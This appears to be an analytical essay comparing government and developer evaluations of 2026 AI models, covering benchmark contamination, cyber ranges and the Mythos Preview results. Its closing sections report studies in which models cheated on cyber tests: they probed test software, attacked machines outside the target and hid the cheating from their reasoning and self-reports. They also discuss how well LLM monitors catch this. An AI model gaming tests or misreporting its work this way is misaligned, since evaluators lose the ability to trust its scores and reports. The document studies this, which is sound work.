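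Statisticians have also questioned whether the method suits AI models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and far more questions than the exams the standard tools were made for. Models' abilities may also be bunched together. CAISI's 35 models are a very small group by the standards of such exams. CAISI chose the simplest version of the method, in which every task distinguishes equally well between strong and weak models, and cites its strong predictive performance.

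### Why V4 did worse on CAISI's tests

On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, V4 scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which is secret, V4 scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. Contamination may have raised V4's score on the public test.

On PortBench, Opus 4.6 has 1.9 times V4's odds of success. If Opus knew none of the SWE-bench answers and its true advantage is the same on both tests, V4 would score about 66% on SWE-bench without knowing any answers. To reach 74%, V4 would have had to know the answers to about 23% of the tasks in advance.

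That is possible, but the scores of GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's small model, make it less convincing. GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% on SWE-bench and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4, so by the same calculation it would have had to have learned roughly 26% of the answers beforehand. Either both models had been trained on far more of the test than Opus had, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 suggest the second, since they are 2 points apart on SWE-bench and 18 points apart on PortBench.

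The contrast between the two tests may also be partly luck. CAISI's later assessment gave V4's scores standard errors of 2.8 points on SWE-bench and 5.4 on PortBench. If Opus 4.6's PortBench score is about as uncertain as that of its successor, Opus 4.8, the gap on PortBench exceeds the gap on SWE-bench by only about 1.4 standard errors. This calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty, because both models attempted the same tasks. Even so, these two tests alone are weak evidence that V4 does especially badly on secret tests.

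#### Agent software and budgets

DeepSeek and CAISI both ran V4 on SWE-bench Verified, and V4 scored almost 7 points lower in CAISI's test. DeepSeek used its own agent software, with a command line, a file editor and up to 500 steps. CAISI used a standard agent from Inspect, AISI's testing software, with a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens, a measure that gives input tokens less weight. Opus 4.6 scored only about 2 points lower in CAISI's results than in DeepSeek's table, so it was level with V4 in DeepSeek's table but 5 points ahead in CAISI's results.

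CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of differences in prompts, agent software and budgets. Even under identical conditions, a fixed budget can hold back a model that reasons at length more than a concise one. If CAISI's setup lowered V4's score on PortBench as much as it did on SWE-bench, that would account for five or six of the 16 points between V4 and Opus. CAISI could test this by rerunning PortBench with a larger budget and DeepSeek's agent software.

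UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) also compared V4 and other models on AISI's own secret hacking tasks, at 2.5 million tokens per attempt and then at 50 million. The higher token limit did not change which closed models the open ones matched. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to find the best prompts or tools for them.

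#### The choice of benchmarks

DeepSeek's report covers many tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding, but omits the three on which CAISI found V4 clearly behind: CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, but it could have included a hacking test. The difference in tests explains a good part of the disagreement without anyone having cheated or made a mistake. Even on CAISI's figures, V4 is level with Opus 4.6 in science and slightly ahead in mathematics.

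Private tests can favour either side, depending on who writes them. DeepSeek-AI also built a private set of 30 office tasks in Chinese, such as drafting a marketing proposal, and had people compare the results without knowing which model had produced them. V4 won or drew against Opus 4.6 in 63% of comparisons. The test is reasonable for a company with many Chinese customers, but it has little bearing on whether V4 could find a flaw in a web server.

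#### Tuning or a difference in skill

DeepSeek may also have tuned V4 to the kinds of task in well-known tests without making it better at unfamiliar ones. A model with less general ability would get much the same scores, so CAISI's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. New bug-fixing tasks in the style of SWE-bench would help distinguish tuning from memorisation, because a model that had memorised answers would do worse on them. A model tuned to the format would do worse only when the format changed.

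There is better evidence that memorised answers don't fully explain the gap. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, even though that test is built from public hacking challenges that V4 also had the chance to learn. On 70 of AISI's secret hacking tasks, V4 performed about as well as Opus 4.5, a model released five months earlier. The result was similar on DeepSeek's own secret coding test, which used 30 of about 200 tasks collected from its engineers. V4 solved 67%, compared with 70% for Opus 4.5 and 47% for the weaker Sonnet 4.5. With only 30 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 9 points, but DeepSeek had no obvious reason to design a test on which its model would lose.

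AISI found a larger gap in a simulated attack on a company network, where V4 did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, then seven months old. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) takes AISI's results as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores on narrower tests suggest. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI is more cautious, since it had few simulated networks to test on and could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going.

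The choice of benchmarks and a real difference in some skills are the explanations these results best support. The agent setup explains some of the gap in coding. Contamination may have raised V4's public scores, but CAISI's figures don't show that it raised them more than it raised those of a comparable American model.

### Can outsiders trust a secret test?

Nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench's hidden test cases reject correct programs, as OpenAI found many of SWE-bench's did. CAISI does not give the number of tasks, but V4's standard error of 5.4 points implies fewer than about 90, if CAISI calculated it in the usual way. When it published the evaluation, CAISI promised a fuller description of PortBench, but a description would not let anyone repeat the test.

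Without the two secret tests, V4 still scores below or level with GPT-5.5 on all seven that remain, so its lag behind the best American model does not depend on secret evidence. Its lag behind Opus 4.6 does depend on that evidence, because V4 beats Opus on four of the seven, is only 1 point behind on GPQA-Diamond, and averages 80% to Opus's 81%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the hacking benchmark, on which CAISI estimated part of V4's score. Someone who discounts tests that outsiders cannot inspect can therefore accept that V4 was behind the frontier and still doubt that it was eight months behind.

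Because the model's weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can download it and run the public benchmarks with the settings and budgets that CAISI published. CAISI could also make PortBench easier to check without making it public. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing each model's result on each task, so that researchers can find faulty tasks and test whether a benchmark measures one coherent ability. CAISI could release such results with the tasks identified only by number. Researchers could then spot a task that strong models fail and weak ones pass, though they would still need CAISI to explain why.

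Outsiders can't inspect DeepSeek's private tests either. Its staff wrote the coding tasks, chose which 30 to keep and ran the models. DeepSeek also had a product to sell, so if CAISI's score on secret tests deserves less trust because outsiders can't check it, DeepSeek's private results deserve at least as much skepticism, except where they count against the company.

CAISI's neutrality is also open to doubt, because it belongs to the US government, which competes with China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasts CAISI's chart, in which the gap between American and Chinese models widens, with an index by the company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stays roughly constant. Critics could also point to NIST's 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which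 reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and presented their growing use as a national concern.

But CAISI also publishes results that do not suit that agenda. In 2026 it reversed its finding on cost, reporting that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model it considered that was close enough to V4 in ability and price for a fair comparison. The British results matter more, because AISI used different tasks and has no mandate to promote American technology, although Britain is a close ally of the United States and not a neutral country. AISI also found V4 behind, by five months on narrow hacking tasks and by more than seven months on a simulated network.

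It is also unclear which result American officials would prefer, since a large lead makes American companies look good and a small one strengthens the case for export controls and for building faster. Qian observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, while people in Washington have kept describing China as catching up.

The disagreement over whether the gap is widening may come partly from the units used. CAISI's chart measures ability on a scale with no upper limit, while the Artificial Analysis index runs from 0 to 100, which compresses differences near the top. A lag in months can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. If the leading models improve by 20 points a month, a model six months behind trails by 120 points. If they speed up to 40 points a month, a model four months behind trails by 160.

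### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, another Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Z.ai rated the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but that its overall ability was on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

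GLM-5.2's coding scores are very similar to V4's. It got 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 41.7% on PortBench, well below the 60% Opus 4.6 scored on PortBench. CAISI cited the PortBench result against Z.ai's claim, but the claim also fails on the public test, SWE-bench, where Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. Opus 4.8's odds of solving a task are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so the gap between these two models is no wider on the secret test, PortBench. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench and 5 times on PortBench. Whether a Chinese model seems to do worse on the secret test therefore depends heavily on which American model it is compared with.

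CAISI again ran the model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers. It used a compressed version of the weights, apparently the one Z.ai provides to users, and reproduced the company's results on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics contest to check that compression had not seriously harmed performance. The model's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a short prompt, recommended by Z.ai, on how to lay out its answer. An evaluator who had not looked for that prompt would have underestimated the model without having reason to suspect it.

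AISI's results for GLM-5.2 are close to CAISI's. The model matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks and Opus 4.5 on the simulated network, which puts it four to seven months behind. In AISI's earlier tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months. AISI warns that the figures do not predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

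### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The company reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 30 on which K3 beat Opus 4.8, but notes that none of the 35 tested hacking.

UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. One of its two main tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the American models did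 so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Like V4, K3 looked close to the frontier on its developer's tests and well behind on the governments' tests. But ExploitBench is public, so the gap there cannot have appeared because the test was secret. The governments tested a skill that Moonshot had left out of its report, and their results do not contradict any score Moonshot published.

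Even when no government is involved, the estimated lag behind the American frontier depends on the choice of benchmarks. Using the Artificial Analysis index, which gives most of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, scaling01 calculated that the American frontier had reached K3's level 1.2 to 1.6 months before K3's release. Using an index by the research group Epoch AI, the figure was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch's index also uses item response theory, but it estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models instead of assuming that all benchmarks do so equally well.

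The K3 assessment is weaker than the other two in several ways. CAISI's overall cyber rating for K3 rests on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than for other models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the assessment does not name the American models behind the 76.2% average. Nobody can therefore check the comparison, even though the benchmark is public. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 had given Mythos Preview 57.2% on the same benchmark and GPT-5.5 40.7%, so the joint K3 assessment must have used newer models, a different setup or both. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two assessments, which suggests that the setup changed at least a little.

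The evaluators also had less control over K3. They ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they do not explain. Because the weights were still unpublished, someone else was probably running the model and could have read the prompts. A public benchmark is a sensible choice under those conditions, since its contents are already available to anyone. Days earlier, AISI had said it would run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were released. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so evaluators can now run K3 without sending prompts to Moonshot.

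## Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to its launch partners, such as Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

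### The claim and the doubts

The main evidence came from Anthropic's own staff. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, which largely ruled out the possibility that Mythos had seen them in its training data. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Mythos found it in about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen lesser findings. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced working attacks 181 times, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

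Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. They instead published cryptographic hashes of some of the reports. A hash is a short string calculated from a document, and any change to the document changes the hash. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company had the same report in April. Until then, outsiders can't use the hash to judge whether the flaw is serious. Anthropic also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

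In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that the model was a modest improvement. Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 zero-days. On CyberGym, a public test of reproducing known flaws, the score had risen only from 66.6% to 83.1%. Other researchers had reported that small open-weight models could find some of the same flaws, and that the Firefox test ran with important security features switched off. Newport concluded that readers should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone verifies them independently.

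The Firefox objection is correct. Anthropic's system card says that the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, and that almost every successful run used the same two flaws. The 181 successes therefore show that Mythos could reliably carry out one kind of attack, not 181 different ones. The argument from small models is weaker. AISLE, the start-up behind the best-known of those experiments, acknowledged that it had given the models the faulty function directly, often with hints, whereas Mythos had a whole project's source code and a suggestion of which file to start with.

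Security professionals were mostly in between. In Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), the head of the security firm Semgrep called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the wider reaction went beyond the evidence. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with for months if not years, and that Mythos differed mainly in needing less detailed instructions.

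### AISI's test

AISI tested Mythos before its announcement, on tasks it had prepared itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The more important result came from a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has around 20 machines in four separate sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent starts inside the network without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it controls everything.

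Mythos was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show a weakness with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT section.

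Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In AISI's first evaluation of GPT-5.5, it did so in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

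| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Plausible true rate (95% interval) | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | never |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 3 of 10 |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples, and they are very wide. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts might have a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to about 60%. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally capable and each finished about 45% of the time, a gap at least as large as 3 against 6 would still appear in about a quarter of comparisons. The average number of steps is a steadier measure because an attempt that stalls at step 25 counts for more than one that stalls at step 5.

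A single completed attack shows that the model can carry one out, even if its success rate is uncertain. An attacker who can keep trying also needs only one success. At a true success rate of 11%, ten independent attempts would give a 69% chance of at least one success, and at 30% the chance would be 97%. On a real network, however, an early failure might alert the defenders and cause later attempts to fail.

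AISI's figures probably understate what Mythos could do on this range, because it was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by AISI staff, found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets than older ones do. A fixed budget can therefore hide part of the difference between generations.

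The change of checkpoint also made it harder to tell how far ahead Anthropic was. Anthropic had expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Within weeks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some of these comparisons used the early checkpoint, while Anthropic's partners had the stronger one from the first day. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and estimated that the released version of Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. OpenAI had probably not caught up, but it had come close much sooner than Anthropic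 predicted.

### How designers build a range

AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), including public ones whose solutions players had posted online. Ghanem (2025), a member of AISI's staff, explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that it moved on because a typical CTF has few false leads and only a handful of Linux machines. These machines can all reach one another, so the agent can quickly scan the whole network.

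A range is closer to a real company's network. Firewalls divide it, so an agent has to take over one machine before it can see the next. Some machines run Windows, and some offer no route further into the network. A document in one part of the network may contain a clue about another part, and the agent has to remember that clue and use it much later. AISI builds the range from virtual machines on its own physical servers, which lets it control the network closely and run unpatched software safely.

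The designer also has to plan at least one complete route through the network and make sure it works. Anthropic describes the weaknesses along these routes as ordinary ones, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The difficulty comes from linking them across many machines.

AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained initial access to the network. Ghanem said there were many ways to gain that access, and that AISI was more interested in whether a model could use it.

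Few people have the skills to build a realistic range, and as Ghanem pointed out, most of them are busy defending real company networks. Software can assemble ranges automatically from a stock of weaknesses, but the clues are hard to keep consistent across the whole network. AISI had only two ranges, compared with 95 narrower tasks, when it tested the newer Mythos checkpoint.

### What AISI publishes and what it keeps back

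AISI publishes the number of steps in The Last Ones, its estimate of the human time needed, the token budget, the number of completed attacks and each model's average progress as it uses tokens. It has also written a paper describing its ranges in more detail. It releases its testing software for free, including Inspect Cyber, a package for building and running tests of hacking agents, but it has not released The Last Ones. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists The Last Ones as not open source and describes it as a measurement study rather than an open benchmark.

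Neither of AISI's reports on Mythos gives a reason for keeping the range closed. Good reasons can be inferred from how ranges work, but they are not statements of AISI's policy.

First, one leaked route gives away the whole attack. Leaking one of 95 separate tasks loses the evaluator about 1% of the test, while leaking the route through The Last Ones loses AISI one of its very few ranges. Even partial hints could raise a model's completion rate a lot, because the model has to get through every step. If all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, a model that finishes 30% of the time must succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time. If hints raised that to 99%, it would finish 72% of the time.

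Real steps are not equally hard. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a map of each simulated network, the specific weaknesses in it and other hints, the model's success rate at spreading through the networks rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. That is a large gain, but the model still failed more than half of the tasks. A full walkthrough, with every command in order, would presumably help more.

A leaked range is also slow to replace, and replacing it would interrupt the record of comparable results. AISI can compare models from GPT-4o to Mythos because it tested them all on the same network. When it estimates how long a task models can complete, AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens, accepting scores it knows are too low so that results stay comparable over time. In February 2026, it used this method to estimate that the length of tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months.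 A new range would be of unknown difficulty, so AISI would have to run the older models on it before comparing them with newer ones.

The danger of helping attackers is harder to judge. The weaknesses in the ranges are familiar to any professional, so a list of them would teach a skilled attacker little. But someone could use a working range with automatic scoring to train an attacking agent, which would practise on it thousands of times. The attack routes may also resemble real ones. SpecterOps, the security company that helped AISI design and build its ranges, advertises scenarios drawn from attacks its staff have carried out for clients.

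SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* also offers ranges to AI companies, including dozens of ready-made scenarios. A developer could therefore practise on networks by the same designers, with similar routes, without seeing The Last Ones. Nothing suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI gained an advantage this way. AISI could still ask developers whether they have bought ranges from its supplier and publish the answers without revealing anything about the test.

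### A range that anyone can inspect

AgentCyberRange, from researchers at Fudan University in China, contains eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total, and a separate set of 110 flaws in 15 web applications. Liu and colleagues released the networks and the software that runs and grades the tests. Each network has 15 to 23 machines, about the size of The Last Ones. Across the eight networks, 113 machines are decoys that play no part in the attack. Some of the networks include antivirus software, traps for intruders, or a simulated defender that reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans.

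GPT-5.5 did best, solving an average of 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. The figure rises to 43.9% if a task counts as solved when any of three attempts succeeds. These percentages are not directly comparable with AISI's 3 of 10, which counts only complete takeovers. Liu and colleagues also set different limits, stopping each attempt after 500 steps or two hours.

Anyone who doubts these results can rerun them with a larger budget or look for a broken step that makes a network impossible to finish, but outsiders cannot do this for AISI's ranges. When Mythos first stalled in Cooling Tower, readers could not tell whether the step was hard or broken. Only people with access to the range could check, until the newer checkpoint finished it and showed that it could be completed.

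Publishing the networks exposes them to contamination, as with any public test, and does not give users access to the models. Liu and colleagues did not test Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. They had to exclude 12 trials from Opus 4.7's score because the model refused to continue for safety reasons. AISI asks developers for helpful-only versions of their models, and could run one of these on an open range as well as on its own range. That would give outsiders one result from a restricted model on a test they can inspect.

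### What the result confirmed

AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once it had access. No model had demonstrated this on the range before April. The result fits Anthropic's account of a clear improvement over Opus 4.6.

The range did not test Anthropic's most prominent claim, that Mythos could find unknown flaws in the world's most important software. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Epoch AI found a large improvement in turning known flaws into working attacks but could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding new ones. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose in May to 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free use to the search, and older models with the same funding might have found many of them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software,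 Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

AISI also made the attack easier than a real one. It directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no active defenders and lacked the security software that companies commonly use. The model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, so it could try a stolen password on every machine. For these reasons, AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

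Liu and colleagues tested other models, but their results suggest that defences would matter. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, agents could alter the file and regain access. But the agents also repeatedly set off the traps and left warnings in the logs, which might have led a real security team to them.

AISI had long known about this gap. In 2025 Ghanem described a model's ability to avoid detection as probably the first thing to check. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also called for tests with active defenders and warned that models may soon exhaust undefended ranges. AISI has said it is building ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to intruders.

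### Government results in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Mythos described the range result on the day of the announcement, almost a week before AISI did. Anthropic credited unnamed external partners, but the details match AISI's ranges. The card mentions the failure on the industrial range and the lack of defences. It gives the human time as "over 10 hours", while AISI gives 20. It reports that Mythos solved the range but omits that it failed in seven of ten attempts.

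Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 names AISI and shows a clearer disagreement between the two. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 fell short of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and was substantially behind it in exploiting flaws. In its part of the card, quoted in onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*, AISI reported that Opus 5 had finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts and performed comparably to both Mythos models.

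Both judgements may be correct. Anthropic based its judgement partly on tests of turning flaws in browsers and other software into new attacks, while The Last Ones mainly requires a model to link familiar weaknesses. The range also does little to distinguish between models that finish it most of the time, and with ten attempts each, the difference between 8 successes and 6 is not statistically significant. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a finding less reassuring than its own.

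OpenAI and Google also report outside cyber tests. In Epoch AI's catalogue of public results, the outside scores from the two companies' documents are by Irregular, a private evaluator, and the AISI scores are from AISI's charts. OpenAI also has 15 ranges of its own and counts one as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would pass such a range 99.7% of the time, and one with a 10% chance would pass 81% of the time. A pass in OpenAI's system card and 3 out of 10 in an AISI report could therefore describe the same level of skill.

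### How far the test should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much AISI's test adds to Anthropic's word that Mythos can carry out a complete attack on a small, poorly defended network without human help. The rule multiplies the odds that this claim is true before the test by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the test result is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers are only illustrative.

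Anthropic's claim is weak evidence, because a company may gain from announcing a powerful model whether or not the announcement is true. If Anthropic would make the claim 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the claim is 1.5 times as likely to be made when true. If a reader starts by giving it a 50% chance of being true, the odds rise to 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

Suppose AISI would report a completed attack 80% of the time if the statement were true and 10% of the time if it were false, perhaps because the route had leaked or the grading was faulty. A report would then multiply the odds by 8, bringing them to 12 to 1 and raising the probability to 92%.

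Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the claim and the test are separate evidence. They partly overlap, because Anthropic's system card already reported the outside range test. A reader can avoid counting the test twice by ignoring the company's claim, which is more or less what Newport recommends. AISI's test alone would then raise the probability from 50% to 89%, and the company's claim adds little once there is a good outside test.

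The test is weaker evidence if the developer can influence its outcome. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the arrangement would produce a favourable result whether or not the statement is true, for example because the developer had seen the range. The chance of a reported success becomes 84% if the statement is true and 28% if it is false. The ratio of these chances falls from 8 to 3, and the final probability that the statement is true falls from 92% to 82%. One in five is probably too pessimistic here, since AISI commissioned the range, ran the test and published the failure on Cooling Tower along with the success.

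Dependence on the developer for elicitation usually causes the opposite error, because a capable model may fail if AISI does not know which settings and tools suit it. If this lowers a capable model's chance of success from 80% to 50%, a reported success is still strong evidence, raising the probability that the model is capable from 60% to 88%. A failure is much less reassuring, because it lowers that probability from 60% to only about 45%, instead of 25%. Readers should therefore have given less weight to the first failure on Cooling Tower than to the success on The Last Ones.

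The developer also decides whether a test happens at all. Anthropic later kept another model, Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Without an outside test, a reader who began at even odds would have stayed at 60%. If companies withheld the models most likely to embarrass them, the published government results would also give too favourable a picture of the untested models.

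A ratio of 8 is reasonable only for the narrow statement that AISI tested. Anthropic's broader claim is that Mythos surpasses nearly everyone at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Success on a range full of familiar weaknesses might be only twice as likely if that claim were true as if it were false, which would raise the claim's probability from 60% to 75%.

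## British tests in which models broke the rules

When AISI keeps a task secret, the developer cannot train a model on the answer. But during the test, the model may still find the answer in the test environment, attack the software that runs the test, or leave the environment altogether.

### AISI's study of cheating

In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models cheated in its cyber tests. It defines cheating as an action outside a task's scope, or against its rules, that aims at a shortcut the task should not permit. As in CAISI's earlier search of its own transcripts, an action can count as cheating even if the model did not mean to deceive anyone.

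The study covered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. All of them tried to cheat in some runs, although AISI did not prompt them to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how developers train their models. Five models are too few to rule out a link between capability and cheating.

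AISI used a language model as a monitor to read the reasoning and actions in each run and label both the whole run and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how often it missed cheating by testing it on examples that people had found. Because the monitor may miss cases, AISI describes its rates as lower bounds.

The reported cheating rates are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs, and the monitor catches 80% of those but also flags 2% of honest runs. The reported rate will be 0.8 × 10% + 0.02 × 90%, or 9.8%. If the monitor flags 5% of honest runs, the reported rate will be 12.5%, which is higher than the true rate. AISI may also have underestimated how much cheating the monitor misses, because AISI's examples include only cheating that people had spotted.

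Asking the models about cheating did not work well either, because they did not consistently admit to it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Models often left the cheating out of their chain of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work. Opus 4.7 chooses how much reasoning to write before each action, and it rarely wrote any before the action that AISI classed as cheating. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

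#### Are AISI's published scores clean?

AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in those results. But AISI defines successful cheating as cheating that nobody caught, so its not knowing of any is weak evidence that none occurred. The manual review is better evidence, but AISI does not report how many transcripts its staff read in full or how often two readers agreed.

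Long transcripts are hard to check. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that their AI judge missed more cheating in transcripts of over 100 messages, where a single suspicious command was easy to overlook. Their runs averaged about 3.7 million tokens, while AISI allows up to 100 million for an attempt on a cyber range. Outsiders cannot repeat AISI's review because publishing the transcripts would reveal the tasks. AISI has probably removed obvious cheating from its scores, but there is no way to tell how much subtle cheating remains.

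#### A comparison on a public test

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company dreadnode measured cheating on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. They ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from the set and gave the models web search tools. Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Runs with attempted cheating | Passes without cheating | Passes with cheating |
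|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 33.0% | 132 | 78 |
| Cheating forbidden | 18.6% | 174 | 30 |
| Cheating means automatic failure | 8.5% | 174 | 11 |

When the instructions did not prohibit cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated. Under those instructions, 78 passes involved cheating, which was 37.1% of passes and 15% of all runs. On the same benchmark, CAISI had found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of runs.

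Method partly explains the difference. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the transcript contained any sign of cheating, even if the model could have solved the task without it. They also gave the models no rule at first, so some may have thought looking up a solution was allowed.

Honest passes rose by 42 once the instructions forbade cheating, although the second row of the table leaves out one model whose run was invalid. Many models had therefore cheated on tasks they could solve. With no rule, GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, only two of them honestly, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. Under the simple rule it passed nine honestly, so its first score of ten was a better guide to its ability than the corrected score of two.

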